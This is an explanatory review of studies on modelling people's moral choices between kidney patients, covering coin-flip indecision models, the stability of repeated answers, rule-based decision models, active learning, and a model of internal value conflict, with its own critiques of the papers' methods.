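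The Max-U formula leads to a coin flip in fewer cases than its description implies. Both patients' utilities are above the threshold of 0.5, so according to the description the respondent should flip a coin. But the flip scores 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7, less than A's 1.0, so without random error the respondent would choose A. A flip scores highest only when the lower utility exceeds the threshold by more than the difference between the two patients' utilities.

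A more serious problem is that Dom makes B slightly more likely than A, although A has the higher utility, because its predictions depend only on each patient's worst disadvantage. Dom cannot describe a respondent who flips a coin because of conflict but weighs all the patients' features when choosing between them. McElfresh and colleagues acknowledge that Dom is only one possible model of conflict.

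These models don't assume that people hesitate only when the options are nearly equal, but they mostly keep completeness. McElfresh and colleagues assume that every respondent has an underlying utility for each patient, and that other considerations sometimes stop the respondent from acting on it. A respondent with no settled ranking of the patients doesn't fit this assumption. Dom comes closest to representing such a person, because it never adds up the patients' features.

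### Min-δ is Davidson's model

Min-δ turns out to be Davidson's model of ties with the utilities doubled. Its three probabilities are in the ratio

P(A) : P(B) : P(coin) = e^(u(A) − u(B)) : e^(u(B) − u(A)) : e^λ

Multiplying all three terms by e^(u(A) + u(B)) does not change the ratio, and gives

e^(2u(A)) : e^(2u(B)) : e^λ × e^(u(A) + u(B))

If each patient's strength is π = e^(2u), the first two terms are π(A) and π(B), and the third is e^λ√(π(A)π(B)). This is Davidson's formula, with e^λ in place of his constant ν.

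Because of the doubling, Min-δ gives A 69% of the answers that remain when the coin flips are left out, compared with 60% in a Bradley-Terry model with the same utilities. The doubling matters only when the weights have an upper limit. If the researcher can estimate utilities of any size, halving every weight cancels it out.

McElfresh and colleagues require the threshold λ to be positive in Min-δ, because a respondent who made no errors would otherwise never flip a coin. But with random error, a threshold of zero already gives all three answers the same chance when the patients are equal. Because λ must be positive, the model cannot describe somebody who flips a coin between equal patients less than a third of the time.

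### When an undecided person has to choose

McElfresh and colleagues also modelled what people do if they would like to flip a coin but must pick a patient. In the first stage, the respondent draws one of the three answers with the probabilities above. If the answer is a patient, they give it. If it is the coin, they go on to a second stage. With probability q they keep drawing until they get a patient, and with probability 1 − q they pick a patient at random. The chance that they end up choosing A is

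q × P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) + (1 − q) × (P(A) + ½P(coin))

The paper's text and appendix both define q as the chance of drawing again, but its equation has q and 1 − q reversed.

Under Min-δ, a respondent comparing the two patients chooses A 69% of the time if they always draw again and 61% if they always pick at random. These cases match the two predictions that McElfresh and colleagues rejected in their first experiment. Discarding the coin flips is equivalent to assuming that everyone always draws again (q = 1), and counting them as half-votes is equivalent to assuming that everyone always picks at random (q = 0). When people had to choose, the majority patients received 83%, about halfway between the predictions of 89% and 77%. If everyone behaved alike, this would correspond to a q of 0.54.

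However, undecided people may have other ways of answering. Shafir and colleagues describe an experiment by Slovic with two gift packages. One had $20 in cash and an $18 coupon book. The other had a $32 coupon book and an unspecified amount of cash, and each participant filled in the amount, say $10, that would make the packages equally attractive. A week later they had to choose one. If the packages were equal to them, they should have divided about evenly, but 88% chose the package with more of whichever they considered more important, cash or coupons. Slovic found the same pattern with college applicants, car tyres, baseball players and routes to work.

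Shafir and colleagues suggest that people choose this way because the choice is easy to explain and justify. The packages may also never have been equal, because people weigh cash and coupons differently when they fill in a blank and when they choose. If the first explanation is right, a person who finds two kidney patients equal may always fall back on age and so look as if they had a strong preference. The two-stage model leaves this out, because its only alternative to drawing again is to pick at random.

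### Forty comparisons each

To test the models, McElfresh and colleagues recruited two new groups of Mechanical Turk workers in the United States. They removed 18 people from one group and 21 from the other for failing attention checks by giving a kidney to a patient who was already dead. That left 132 people in each group.

Every participant compared 40 pairs of patients. A computer drew the patients' features at random: an age from 25 to 70, one to five drinks and up to two dependents. Each sequence of 40 pairs went to one person who could flip a coin and one who could not. (The main text counts drinks per week, but the appendix describes the question on the screen as drinks per day before diagnosis, which would make one drink more or less a bigger difference.)

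Of the 132 people who could flip a coin, 26 never did. McElfresh and colleagues left them out of the analysis, reasoning that it makes little sense to compare explanations of indecision for people who never show any. This is reasonable for comparing the models, but the results therefore describe only people who flipped at least once.

For each remaining participant, the researchers fitted the models to 20 randomly chosen answers and tested them on the other 20. Each model had three weights and a threshold, and the models of forced answers also had q. The log-likelihood can have several local maxima, so the researchers tried combinations of values spread over the allowed range, with every weight between −1 and 1, and kept the best. They tried 1,000 combinations for people who could flip a coin and 5,000 for people who could not.

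They compared the five models with a standard logit (the logistic model behind Bradley-Terry), a model that answers at random, and a small neural network. The table shows how many participants each model predicted best and its median log-likelihood per answer, both on the 20 test answers.

| Model | Could flip: best for (of 106) | Median score | Had to choose: best for (of 132) | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
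| Min-δ | 29 | −0.85 | 26 | −0.47 |
| Max-δ | 11 | −0.90 | 31 | −0.47 |
| Min-U | 8 | −0.88 | 1 | −0.56 |
| Max-U | 22 | −0.83 | 1 | −0.55 |
| Dom | 0 | −0.95 | 2 | −0.58 |
| Standard logit | 5 | −0.90 | 4 | −0.55 |
| Random answers | 1 | −1.10 | 6 | −0.69 |
| Neural network | 30 | −1.15 | 61 | −0.49 |

McElfresh and colleagues describe the "best" counts in their text as based on the answers used for fitting, but in their table's caption as based on the test answers. The caption must be right, because the neural network reproduced the fitting answers almost perfectly, with median scores of −0.04 and −0.03, and would have come first on them for nearly everyone. In the group who could flip a coin, it was the best model at predicting new answers for 30 people, but its median score was worse than guessing. McElfresh and colleagues attribute this unevenness to overfitting, in which a model learns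 quirks of the particular answers it was fitted to along with the pattern behind them.

They conclude that no single model describes everyone. They also conclude that some people are indecisive for reasons other than near-equality, since Min-δ is not the best model for everyone, and that some indecision models predict people's answers better than the standard logit does, even when people could not choose to flip a coin. If this last conclusion is right, researchers could improve their predictions from forced choices without changing the questions.

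### Does modelling indecision improve predictions of forced choices?

For people who had to choose, Min-δ and Max-δ had a median of −0.47, compared with −0.55 for the standard logit. They typically gave the chosen patient a probability of about 62%, while the standard logit gave 58%.

But Min-δ and Max-δ are opposite theories of indecision, since Min-δ assumes that people hesitate when the gap in utility is small and Max-δ when it is large. If the improvement came from describing indecision correctly, they should not both have improved by the same amount. Both models give A the value u(A) − u(B) and B the value u(B) − u(A), so these values differ by twice the utility gap. Min-U and Max-U don't double the gap, and their median scores are within 0.01 of the logit's.

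The researchers limited every weight to between −1 and 1, so the logit could not make up for this with larger weights. If they entered the number of dependents as a plain count, two patients who differ only by one dependent could be at most 1 apart in utility, and the logit could never give either choice a probability above 73%. The doubled gap in Min-δ and Max-δ raises that limit to 88%. For a respondent who always favours the patient with more dependents, the model that can assign the higher probability to that choice will score better, whatever it assumes about indecision.

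The advantage of Min-δ and Max-δ on forced answers is therefore probably an effect of scale. This is an inference from the formulas and the pattern of scores. McElfresh and colleagues do not report how they scaled the features or give the exact formula for their logit, so the limit may have affected fewer people than this argument suggests. Still, the two-stage model supports this explanation, because for any given utilities, picking at random can only move the predicted chance of a choice closer to 50%. Indecision therefore cannot make these models' predictions more confident. When q is 1, both reduce to a Bradley-Terry model with doubled utilities.

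The code and the anonymised answers are online, so a researcher could settle this by refitting the logit with weights between −2 and 2. If its score rose to about −0.47, the indecision models would no longer have an advantage on forced choices.

Scale would also explain why Max-U was the best model for 22 people who could flip a coin but for only one person who had to choose. McElfresh and colleagues, puzzled by this result, suggest that people may use Max-U only when they can flip a coin, or that the paper's assumptions about forced answers may be wrong. A simpler explanation is that Max-U differs from the logit mainly in which coin flips it predicts. With no flips to predict, it is little more than a logit with small weights, and it does worse than the models that double the gap.

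### Which causes do the coin flips support?

The people who could flip a coin provide better evidence, because two of the models for them, Min-δ and Max-δ, both double the gap and so can be compared on the same scale. Min-δ was the best model for 29 people and Max-δ for 11, and Min-δ's median score was better by 0.05. So people were more likely to flip when the patients were close in utility, which is the usual assumption.

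Neither Min-U nor Max-U doubles the gap. Max-U was best for 22 people and Min-U for eight, and their median scores again differ by 0.05. People therefore seem to have flipped a coin more often between two patients they thought well of than between two they thought badly of. This fits the earlier point that flipping a coin doesn't let people avoid two bad options. Max-U also had the best median score of all the models, without the benefit of doubling, which is the study's best evidence that near-equality isn't the only reason for indecision.

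Dom was not the best model for anyone in this group, but that is weak evidence against conflict as a cause. Dom gives a positive score only when one patient is ahead on all three features. For a respondent who cares about all three, this is true of only about 13% of randomly drawn pairs. Almost half of the pairs are tied on at least one feature, usually dependents, which can take only three values. A patient who is 30 years younger and otherwise identical has a Dom score of zero, even though the respondent has nothing to weigh against the difference in age. This requirement and Dom's odd way of choosing between patients could easily make the model fail even if conflict was a common reason for flipping.

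Fitting the models also can't show whether people were avoiding responsibility. McElfresh and colleagues write that their results on model fit suggest people sometimes randomise largely to avoid a difficult decision, and perhaps also to avoid personal responsibility. But none of the models has a term for responsibility. Min-δ or Min-U with a high threshold would fit someone who flips a coin for every pair to avoid playing god just as well, and that person's answers would count as evidence that people flip when patients are similar or bad.

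### What twenty answers can distinguish

Twenty answers are too few to show why a person flips a coin, though they are enough to show roughly which features that person cares about. McElfresh and colleagues found similar weights whichever model they fitted.

For a participant whose scores match the medians for Max-U and Min-δ (−0.83 and −0.85), the difference of 0.02 per answer adds up to 0.4 over 20 test answers. Max-U therefore makes those answers only about one and a half times as probable as Min-δ does. One or two different answers could easily change which model scores higher.

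Even if the researchers already knew a respondent's utilities and threshold, and asked about patients A and B 20 times, the answers would often favour the wrong model. Min-δ predicts a coin flip 43% of the time and Max-U 31% of the time, so eight or more flips would favour Min-δ and seven or fewer would favour Max-U. But a respondent who followed Min-δ would still produce seven or fewer flips 31% of the time, and one who followed Max-U would produce eight or more 25% of the time. In the study, the researchers also had to estimate the weights and the threshold from 20 other answers. Their 1,000 combinations of these four numbers amount to fewer than six values for each.

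These results therefore don't reliably show which participants hesitate over similar patients (29 by this count) and which hesitate over good ones (22). Some would probably switch groups if they answered another 40 questions. The comparison across all participants is more reliable, since chance should favour Max-U and Min-U about equally often.

Better-chosen pairs would help more than extra random ones. A survey could show one pair of young parents who hardly drink and another pair of older, childless patients who drink more, with the same small age difference within each pair. Min-δ predicts the same number of flips for both pairs, while Max-U predicts more for the parents. The survey could also test conflict by adding pairs in which large advantages on each side cancel out. Min-δ would again predict no change in the number of flips.

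Researchers could also ask participants why they were undecided. A poster by McElfresh and colleagues raises the question of whether people's explanations would match any of the models. Shafir and colleagues warn that people are sometimes unaware of what determined their choices and give spurious reasons. But a participant who writes "I don't think this should be up to me" has reported a motive that no number of coin flips would reveal under these five models. The answers might also depend on where participants live, and everyone in these experiments was in the United States. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a later study of indecision in kidney allocation, cautions that norms about when to be undecided may differ between cultures and institutions.

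## How steady people's moral comparisons are

The standard models treat a person's answers as reports of one fixed preference, each with some random error. Testing this assumption requires showing the same people the same pairs on different days, because a single answer to each question can't distinguish a settled judgement from a passing whim.

### The same patients, ten times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs per session. Most pairs were random, but six appeared in every session. The researchers meant three of these to be easy and three to divide people. They shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients between left and right to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

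The larger of their two studies showed each repeated pair twice per session and analysed 52 people who had answered at least 300 questions. This was one of its hard pairs:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly work hours after the transplant | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

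For each person and pair, the researchers calculated the share of answers that went to the patient the person chose more often. Someone who always chooses the same patient scores 100%, while someone who tosses a coin on all 20 showings averages about 59% rather than 50%, because one patient usually comes out ahead by luck.

The average score was 99% or higher on each of the three easy pairs, but between 86% and 88% on the hard ones. Individual scores on the hard pairs ranged from 50% to 100%, and only five of the 52 people were perfectly steady on all six pairs. In the smaller study, with 19 people, the averages on the three pairs meant to be hard were 90%, 94% and 95%, though most people agreed about two of them.

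Boerstler and colleagues report that people change their answers to controversial pairs around 10–18% of the time. That figure counts only answers that went against a person's usual choice. The averages and spread of the scores imply that a person shown the same hard pair twice would give different answers about one time in five.

Repetition also helps to explain an even split. Patient A in the table received 52.9% of all the answers. Most of that split came from people who steadily disagreed with one another, rather than from people who wavered. If everybody had answered at random, the average score would have been near 59%, but it was 86%.

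### What goes with a change of answer

Most of the evidence is against carelessness as the cause of people's inconsistent answers. Careless people should slip on easy pairs too, and these people hardly ever did. They saw a confirmation window after each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time. On the hard pairs, answers that went against a person's usual choice took a median of eight seconds, compared with six for the rest. But the researchers had already discarded every session in which someone failed an attention check, so carelessness may be more common in surveys without such checks.

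The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the reversals either. The patients in one easy pair differed on all five features, like those in the hard pairs, and people's choices were still 99% steady.

The researchers fitted Bradley-Terry weights to each person's answers and found that people were less steady on hard pairs where the fitted gap between the patients was small (a correlation of 0.43). This result is partly circular, because the answers used to fit the weights included those to the repeated pairs. Someone who splits their answers evenly between two patients pulls the fitted gap towards zero.

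A random utility model predicts more reversals when the gap is small, so the result partly supports the usual premise. But the gap can be small because the patients differ little or because large differences cancel out, as the ten extra years and the dependent might in the table. None of the repeated pairs in the larger study showed two nearly identical patients. Such pairs would have helped to tell these cases apart.

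### Do people change their rule, or only their answers?

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models would choose the same patient, across every pair the features allowed. These are the averages for logistic regression.

| Models compared | Smaller study | Larger study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Different people | 79.9% | 77.7% |
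| Simulated person with one strict rule, different sessions | 90.3% | 89.3% |

The simulated person shows how much disagreement comes just from fitting a model to 60 answers. Real people's models disagreed more, which the researchers take as evidence that people change how they decide between sessions. This doesn't follow, because the simulated person never makes an error, and somebody with fixed weights who sometimes answers at random would also score below 90%. A fairer comparison would have given the simulated person as much random error as real people make.

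People seem to agree with themselves only about five percentage points more than they agree with strangers. The gap is this small partly because the comparison between sessions of the same person used less accurate models, each based on 60 answers, while the comparison between people used models based on all of each person's sessions.

### A change of mind or random error?

Suppose two people each see the same pair ten times. One answers AAAAABBBBB and the other ABBABAABBA. Both get the lowest possible steadiness score, 50%, but the first seems to have changed their mind once, while the second seems to be wavering. Only two of the 252 ways to order five As and five Bs contain a single switch, so random error would rarely produce the first pattern.

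Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied this difference in 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions, held about two days apart on average. Each session had 60 pairs of kidney patients, described by eight features, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. People went against their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. They were again less steady when the fitted gap was small. This time the weights were fitted only to the other pairs, which removes the circularity.

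The researchers then measured how well the model fitted to one session agreed with the model fitted to the next, correcting for chance. They split people at the median of this measure and at the median of steadiness on the repeated pairs.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | People | How their fitted models developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Used few features, and relied increasingly on the most important one |
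| Steady | Unsteady | 49 | Started with more features, then simplified in the same way |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unsteady | Unsteady | 153 | Used many features, whose weights kept moving |

These groups separate drift from error less clearly than they appear to in the table, because erratic answers make a person look unsteady on the repeated pairs and also make each session's fitted model less reliable. That may be why three-quarters of the people were either steady on both measures or unsteady on both.

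Keswani and colleagues report that the total movement in weights rose strongly from session to session for people in the last group, and they treat this as evidence that those people changed their priorities. But the total is a running sum of squared changes, so it can never fall. It would rise even for someone whose priorities stayed the same, because random error makes each session's estimates slightly different.

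The models from two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which is better evidence of drift. If people's priorities were fixed and their errors purely random, the time between sessions should make no difference. The correlation between time and agreement was only −0.12, so most people's priorities probably changed little in two weeks.

### What unsteadiness does to predictions

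Keswani and colleagues trained a separate neural-network version of the Bradley-Terry model for each person, using 80% of that person's answers, and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both. A GPT-2 language model trained on everyone's answers together had a gap of only five points, but it made more errors than the individual models in every group.

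Both drift and random error would make people harder to predict. To look for drift, the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones. The model's error rate should stay constant if people only make random errors, but grow if there is drift. In the group that was unsteady on both measures, the error rate of models trained on the first, third or fourth session grew with the number of questions since training. For the second session, the result fell just short of significance.

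The result for the fourth session is more likely due to tiredness than to a change in people's views about who deserves a kidney. Only the fifth session came after it, so the error rate must have grown during a single session, which took about 22 minutes on average.

### Which answers should a system follow?

Suppose a respondent favours patients who drink less in the first week of a study, then decides that addiction is an illness and ignores drinking in the second. A model fitted to both weeks would give drinking an intermediate weight, which matches neither view. It would be better to fit the model to the later answers. But a respondent who got tired and stopped reading the line about drinking would give the same answers, and in that case the earlier ones would better reflect their view.

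Keswani and colleagues raise this problem about the two groups that came to rely on fewer features. People in these groups may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been saving effort. At the end of the study, people who had completed all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. The ratings matched the fitted weights least well in these same two groups, apparently because people claimed to use more features than their answers reflected. The difference between groups was borderline and did not appear when people ranked the features instead, but it is still a reason not to assume that the steadiest answers are the most faithful.

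Programmers can give recent answers more weight, or use methods that tolerate random errors. Both approaches require programmers to know why a person's answers changed, and Keswani and colleagues argue that an individual's choices alone rarely reveal this. They suggest collecting people's reasons and, in some cases, pointing out their inconsistencies to them.

For a kidney policy, it would make sense to show respondents their conflicting answers and ask which they stand by. The answer someone gives after seeing both should count for more in the policy than one that just came last. Some people will still be unable to say, and a system that averages their answers would hide this.

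### How twenty people reasoned

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation. They asked which features should count and had each person talk through three pairs of patients. One pair was a version of the hard pair shown earlier, and 12 of the 20 people chose patient A in that pair.

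Half of the participants treated a feature non-linearly, for example by applying a threshold. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. One explained that the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Several counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

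People also simplified the comparison by ignoring features that differed only slightly between the patients. If the choice was still hard, some gave each patient points, while others chose based on one feature. On the hard pair, one participant chose B, saying that "in a spot of indecisiveness, I went with the amount of years" the patients would live. Another felt that the pros and cons cancelled out and chose A because A had waited longer.

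Four participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while explaining their reasons. One had said that work hours should be irrelevant, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some of these wanted more information about the patients. (Researchers later went back to the transcripts to code signs of indecision.)

### What a weighted sum misses

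Some participants cared only whether a patient had any dependents, and no single weight on dependents fits them. Others counted dependents only if the patient or the dependents were young. A single weight doesn't fit them either, unless the researcher adds a term that combines dependents and age.

Ignoring small differences causes a deeper problem. One participant looked first at years of life gained, and considered dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years, and the patients are these:

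| | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 0 |
| Y | 16 | 1 |
| Z | 12 | 2 |

X and Y are close in age, so Y wins by having more dependents. Z beats Y for the same reason. But X and Z are eight years apart, so age decides and X beats Z. Someone who follows this rule perfectly will produce this cycle every time and would score 100% for steadiness, but the Bradley-Terry model would still treat the cycle as random error.

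Some evidence still supports the weighted sum. When Keswani and colleagues showed participants five descriptions of how they might have decided, many said that adding up weighted features matched best. They could say which features mattered more, but not by how much.

### Transforming each feature before comparing

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built models intended to capture such rules. The models first transform each feature with its own function, for instance by turning the number of dependents into "none" or "some". They then add up the results and compare the patients. The fitting procedure learns the functions from a person's choices, and each function must either never fall or never rise as its feature increases. One feature's function may also depend on the value of another feature.

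To test whether the method could recover a known rule, the researchers simulated people who followed one. The first simulated person gave a patient one point for standing to gain more years of life than the other, one for having dependents, and one for having waited more than six years. The researchers then added a normally distributed error with variance 1 to the difference in points.

Suppose patient A would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited seven years. Patient B would gain 10 years, has three dependents and has waited two years. A gets two points and B gets one, so the chance of choosing A is Φ(1), or 84%. If B had one dependent instead of three, the chance would stay at 84%. If A had waited five years instead of seven, each patient would have one point and the chance would drop to 50%. A weighted sum would have treated the change in dependents as important and the two years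 of waiting like any other two.

The model recovered the jumps at one dependent and after six years from 1,000 choices by this simulated person. It predicted 76% of new choices correctly, compared with 74% for logistic regression. The table shows the models' average accuracy when fitted to real people's choices from the two studies by Boerstler and colleagues.

| Model | Smaller study (15 people) | Larger study (40 people) | Simulated people |
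|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Bradley-Terry | 90% | 78% | 77% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model clearly beats logistic regression only on simulated people, whose rules the researchers had written to include thresholds and similar shortcuts. On real people it is at most one percentage point better. There may be little room for improvement, because people in the larger study matched their own usual answer only about 93% of the time on repeated pairs, counting easy and hard pairs together. The low Bradley-Terry scores are puzzling, since Bradley-Terry with weighted features is a form of logistic regression.

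Cousins and colleagues emphasise as an advantage that people can inspect the fitted functions. In the model fitted to one real participant, life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents, and the first dependent counted for much more than the second. The model's accuracy was 78%, compared with 76% for logistic regression. It is a plausible account of how the participant decided, but nobody asked the participant whether it was right.

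The models also keep the completeness assumption. Cousins and colleagues prove that their basic conditions give every patient a single score. The main condition is that the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C determine the probability of choosing A over C. With a single score per patient, the fitted models can learn that a patient's second dependent doesn't count, but they can't reproduce the cycle between X, Y and Z or represent a person who cannot rank two patients.

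### Choosing the most informative question

The surveys on COVID-19 policies and heart transplants used active learning, which selects each question based on the previous answers. The most informative questions are often those where the model predicts that either answer is equally likely, and people's answers to these questions are also the least steady.

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* compared active learning with random questioning on simulated people, using up to 50 questions each. One active method asked about the pair closest to the current boundary between choosing A and choosing B. A second, Bayesian method tracked its uncertainty about the person's utilities and picked the question expected to reduce it most.

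Both active methods did better than random questions while preferences were fixed. The simulations then changed a person's weights partway through. With five features and a change after ten questions, the Bayesian method recovered quickly. For example, when people switched to using only their most important feature, it overtook random questions within about ten more questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse. Their earlier questions had been chosen to refine estimates of preferences the person no longer held, and the old answers still influenced which questions came next.

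Actively choosing questions also helps much less when the model of how people decide is wrong. When simulated people used if-then rules but the method fitted a weighted sum, actively chosen questions were at best slightly better than random ones. The advantage shrank as people used more combinations of features, or more features that the survey didn't show.

If people had fixed weights and random error affected only their final answer, as the Thurstone-Mosteller model assumes, the Bayesian method outperformed random questions even when the errors were large. But neither active method had much advantage over random questions if people's weights varied slightly from question to question. This second kind of error might describe somebody who thinks mainly of the dependents in one comparison and mainly of the waiting list in the next.

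Researchers could discount early answers or let the model consider more kinds of rules, but they would first need to know how their respondents depart from the assumptions. Mixing in some random and repeated questions is a sensible precaution, though it makes the survey longer. Without them, an active survey could produce a precise estimate of the wrong preference, and researchers would have no sign of the error.

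### Indecision, learning or inattention?

The reversals probably have several causes. Inattention can't explain most of those that Boerstler and colleagues observed, because people were very steady on the easy pairs and took longer when they departed from their usual answer. Inattention may matter more in the larger study by Keswani and colleagues, where people who were unsteady on both measures answered faster than those who were unsteady only on the repeated pairs. Some people also seem to have learned or simplified their priorities along the way. The remaining reversals, on hard pairs and in both directions, are what we would expect if people were undecided but had to pick someone, or if they saw the two options as nearly equal.

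A survey designed for the purpose could look for different patterns:

| | Inattention | Learning | Indecision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs | Some reversals | Few reversals | Few reversals |
| Order of answers to a hard pair | Scattered | One switch, then steady | Scattered to the end |
| Two showings on the same day | Differ as often as showings a week apart | Differ less often | Differ about as often |

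Both repeated-session studies of kidney choices showed pairs twice in a session, so researchers could already use their data to make the comparison in the last row. But the studies' steadiness scores combine all the showings.

Researchers could distinguish indecision from near-equality in the survey by applying the small-improvement test to pairs on which someone keeps reversing their choice. They could also offer "I can't decide" as an answer in some sessions, as the coin-flip studies offered a coin. If people chose it mainly for the pairs on which they reversed themselves in other sessions, the reversals would be much stronger evidence of indecision.

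Repeating a question would still not identify people who fall back on the same feature whenever they are undecided, as the interviewee who chose by years of life may do. Researchers could detect their indecision only by offering an "undecided" option or asking for their reasons.

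## When a person's own values conflict

People can be undecided because little is at stake between two options, or because a lot is at stake on both sides. A model that gives each option a single utility can't distinguish these cases, since both can produce a small difference in utility. Flanigan and Si's model can, because it gives one person several values that may support different options, which they call internal pluralism. They use the model to study what forced choices fail to capture, and whether a program could learn a person's values faster if the person could say they were undecided.

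### Several rankings in one person

In this model, people judge decision rules that each give an answer for every possible case. If a runaway trolley is about to hit one of two groups, a rule specifies which to spare, no matter who is in each group.

The person has several priorities, and each priority gives a ranking of all the possible rules. Flanigan and Si's examples are size, family and proportionality. A rule ranks higher on size the more often it spares the larger group, and higher on family the more often it spares the person's relatives. It ranks higher on proportionality the closer each protected group's share of the harm is to some ideal share.

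Each ranking is complete and transitive, so a utility function can represent it. Flanigan and Si scale these functions so that no two rules differ by more than 1 on any priority, and they give each priority a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The person's overall ranking can still be incomplete, because they may have no settled way to combine the priorities.

To answer a question about one case, the person compares two rules that differ in that case and agree in all others. For each priority, the utility gap between these rules, multiplied by the priority's weight, is evidence for one option or the other. A standard model would subtract one side's evidence from the other's and keep only the result. Flanigan and Si keep both totals, s⁺ for the first option and s⁻ for the second, and calculate two numbers from them:

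total strength r = s⁺ + s⁻

decisiveness κ = s⁺ − s⁻

Each number has a threshold. The strength threshold τᵣ is the amount of evidence it takes for the choice to matter to the person at all. The decisiveness threshold τₖ is how lopsided the evidence must be to settle the choice.

- If r is below τᵣ, the person is indifferent.
- If r reaches τᵣ but κ, ignoring its sign, is less than τₖ × r, the person is in conflict.
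- Otherwise the person prefers the option with more evidence.

### A sandwich, a plastic bag and a mother

Flanigan and Si illustrate indifference with the choice of whether the trolley should hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag, and conflict with the choice between one's mother and 1,000 strangers.

Suppose a person puts a weight of 0.46 on family, 0.44 on size and 0.10 on avoiding waste, and both thresholds are 0.25. The family and size priorities are as far apart as possible over the mother and the strangers, with a gap of 1 each way. Only the waste priority bears on the sandwich, with a gap of 0.2. (Strictly, changing one case out of many would change a rule's utility only slightly. Flanigan and Si drop this scaling in their simulations, and the example does the same.)

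| Whom or what to spare | Evidence for the first | Evidence for the second | Total strength | Decisiveness | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother or 1,000 strangers | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.02 | Conflict |
| Sandwich or plastic bag | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Indifference |
| Five strangers or one | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 | Clear preference |

The mother and the sandwich both lead by 0.02, so a Bradley-Terry model treats the two questions as identical. At the noise level in Flanigan and Si's simulations, it gives each a 55% chance of being chosen. In the new model, the choice about the sandwich falls below the strength threshold. The choice about the mother is well above it, but her lead is too small to decide the choice, since it would have to reach 0.25 × 0.90, or about 0.23.

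People also make random errors when they report these states. If the evidence is strong enough to matter, the chance of choosing the first option is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(κ − τₖr)))

where a larger β means less noise. The chance of choosing the second option has the same form with the sign of κ reversed, and any remaining probability goes to "conflict". With β at 10, as in the simulations, the person would choose the mother 11% of the time and the strangers 8%, and would report conflict the other 81%. This is the Rao-Kupper model of ties with one change, which is that the threshold for a tie grows with the total strength of the evidence.

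The example depends on how Flanigan and Si define size. Their priority counts only whether a rule spares the larger group, so sparing 1,000 strangers counts no more than sparing two. Someone who thinks every extra life strengthens the case for sparing the strangers needs a different utility function. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that what people say often fits several reasonable formulas, and that people may not know which one they mean.

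### Two kidney patients again

The respondent in the earlier kidney example had reasons worth 1.2 for patient A (age and drinking) and 0.8 for patient B (dependents). The decisiveness is the difference, 0.4, and the total strength is the sum, 2.0. Their ratio is 0.2, so with a decisiveness threshold of 0.25 this respondent is in conflict. Two patients who differ only by 20 years of age also have a gap of 0.4, but conflict is impossible there because the only reason, age, favors one patient.

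The new model also reproduces the pattern behind the small-improvement argument. If patient A gave up the one weekly drink, the evidence for A would rise to 1.3 and the ratio to only 0.24, so the respondent would still be in conflict over A and B. But all the evidence favors the improved version of A over the original, so the respondent prefers the improved version if one drink is enough to pass the strength threshold.

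A fixed threshold on the utility gap can do this only for small improvements. In this model, the range of conflict depends on how strong the opposing reasons are. If the reasons for B weigh 0.8, the respondent is in conflict when the reasons for A weigh between 0.48 and 1.33. The same respondent is never in conflict when every reason favours one patient. Unlike the model of conflict that McElfresh and colleagues tested, this one weighs all the reasons on each side.

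The model assumes a person can put a weight on every priority. Some people instead treat a value as a prohibition, such as never choosing between accident victims by sex, and no amount of evidence on the other side would persuade them to break it. Flanigan and Si concede that very unequal weights can only approximate such a prohibition.

### Where the standard models fit in

Theorem 2.3 of Flanigan and Si covers every model in which the chance of choosing an option depends only on a difference in scores, including Bradley-Terry and Thurstone-Mosteller. It shows that these standard models treat such a person as a special case, in which both thresholds are zero and each priority's evidence about a case never depends on what the rule does in other cases. Under these conditions, the two kinds of model give the same probability for every answer and the same best decision rule.

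The first direction of the proof starts with a score for every possible answer and defines a single priority whose utility for a rule is the sum of the scores of the rule's answers. Changing one answer then changes the utility by the difference between two scores, regardless of the rule's other answers. In the other direction, the thresholds are zero, so only s⁺ − s⁻ affects the answer. That difference is the weighted sum of the priorities' gaps, and it can serve as a single difference in scores.

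When the thresholds are zero, nobody can be indifferent or in conflict, because neither the total strength nor the size of the lead can be less than zero. So a researcher who uses Bradley-Terry can accept that people have more than one value, but still assumes that they can always subtract the reasons on one side from the reasons on the other.

### Aims that no single case can settle

Surveys also assume the theorem's other condition, that priorities apply case by case. This condition fails for anyone who cares how benefits are spread. An egalitarian choosing between two recipients would want to know which of them has lost out in other decisions, and a pairwise comparison doesn't include that information.

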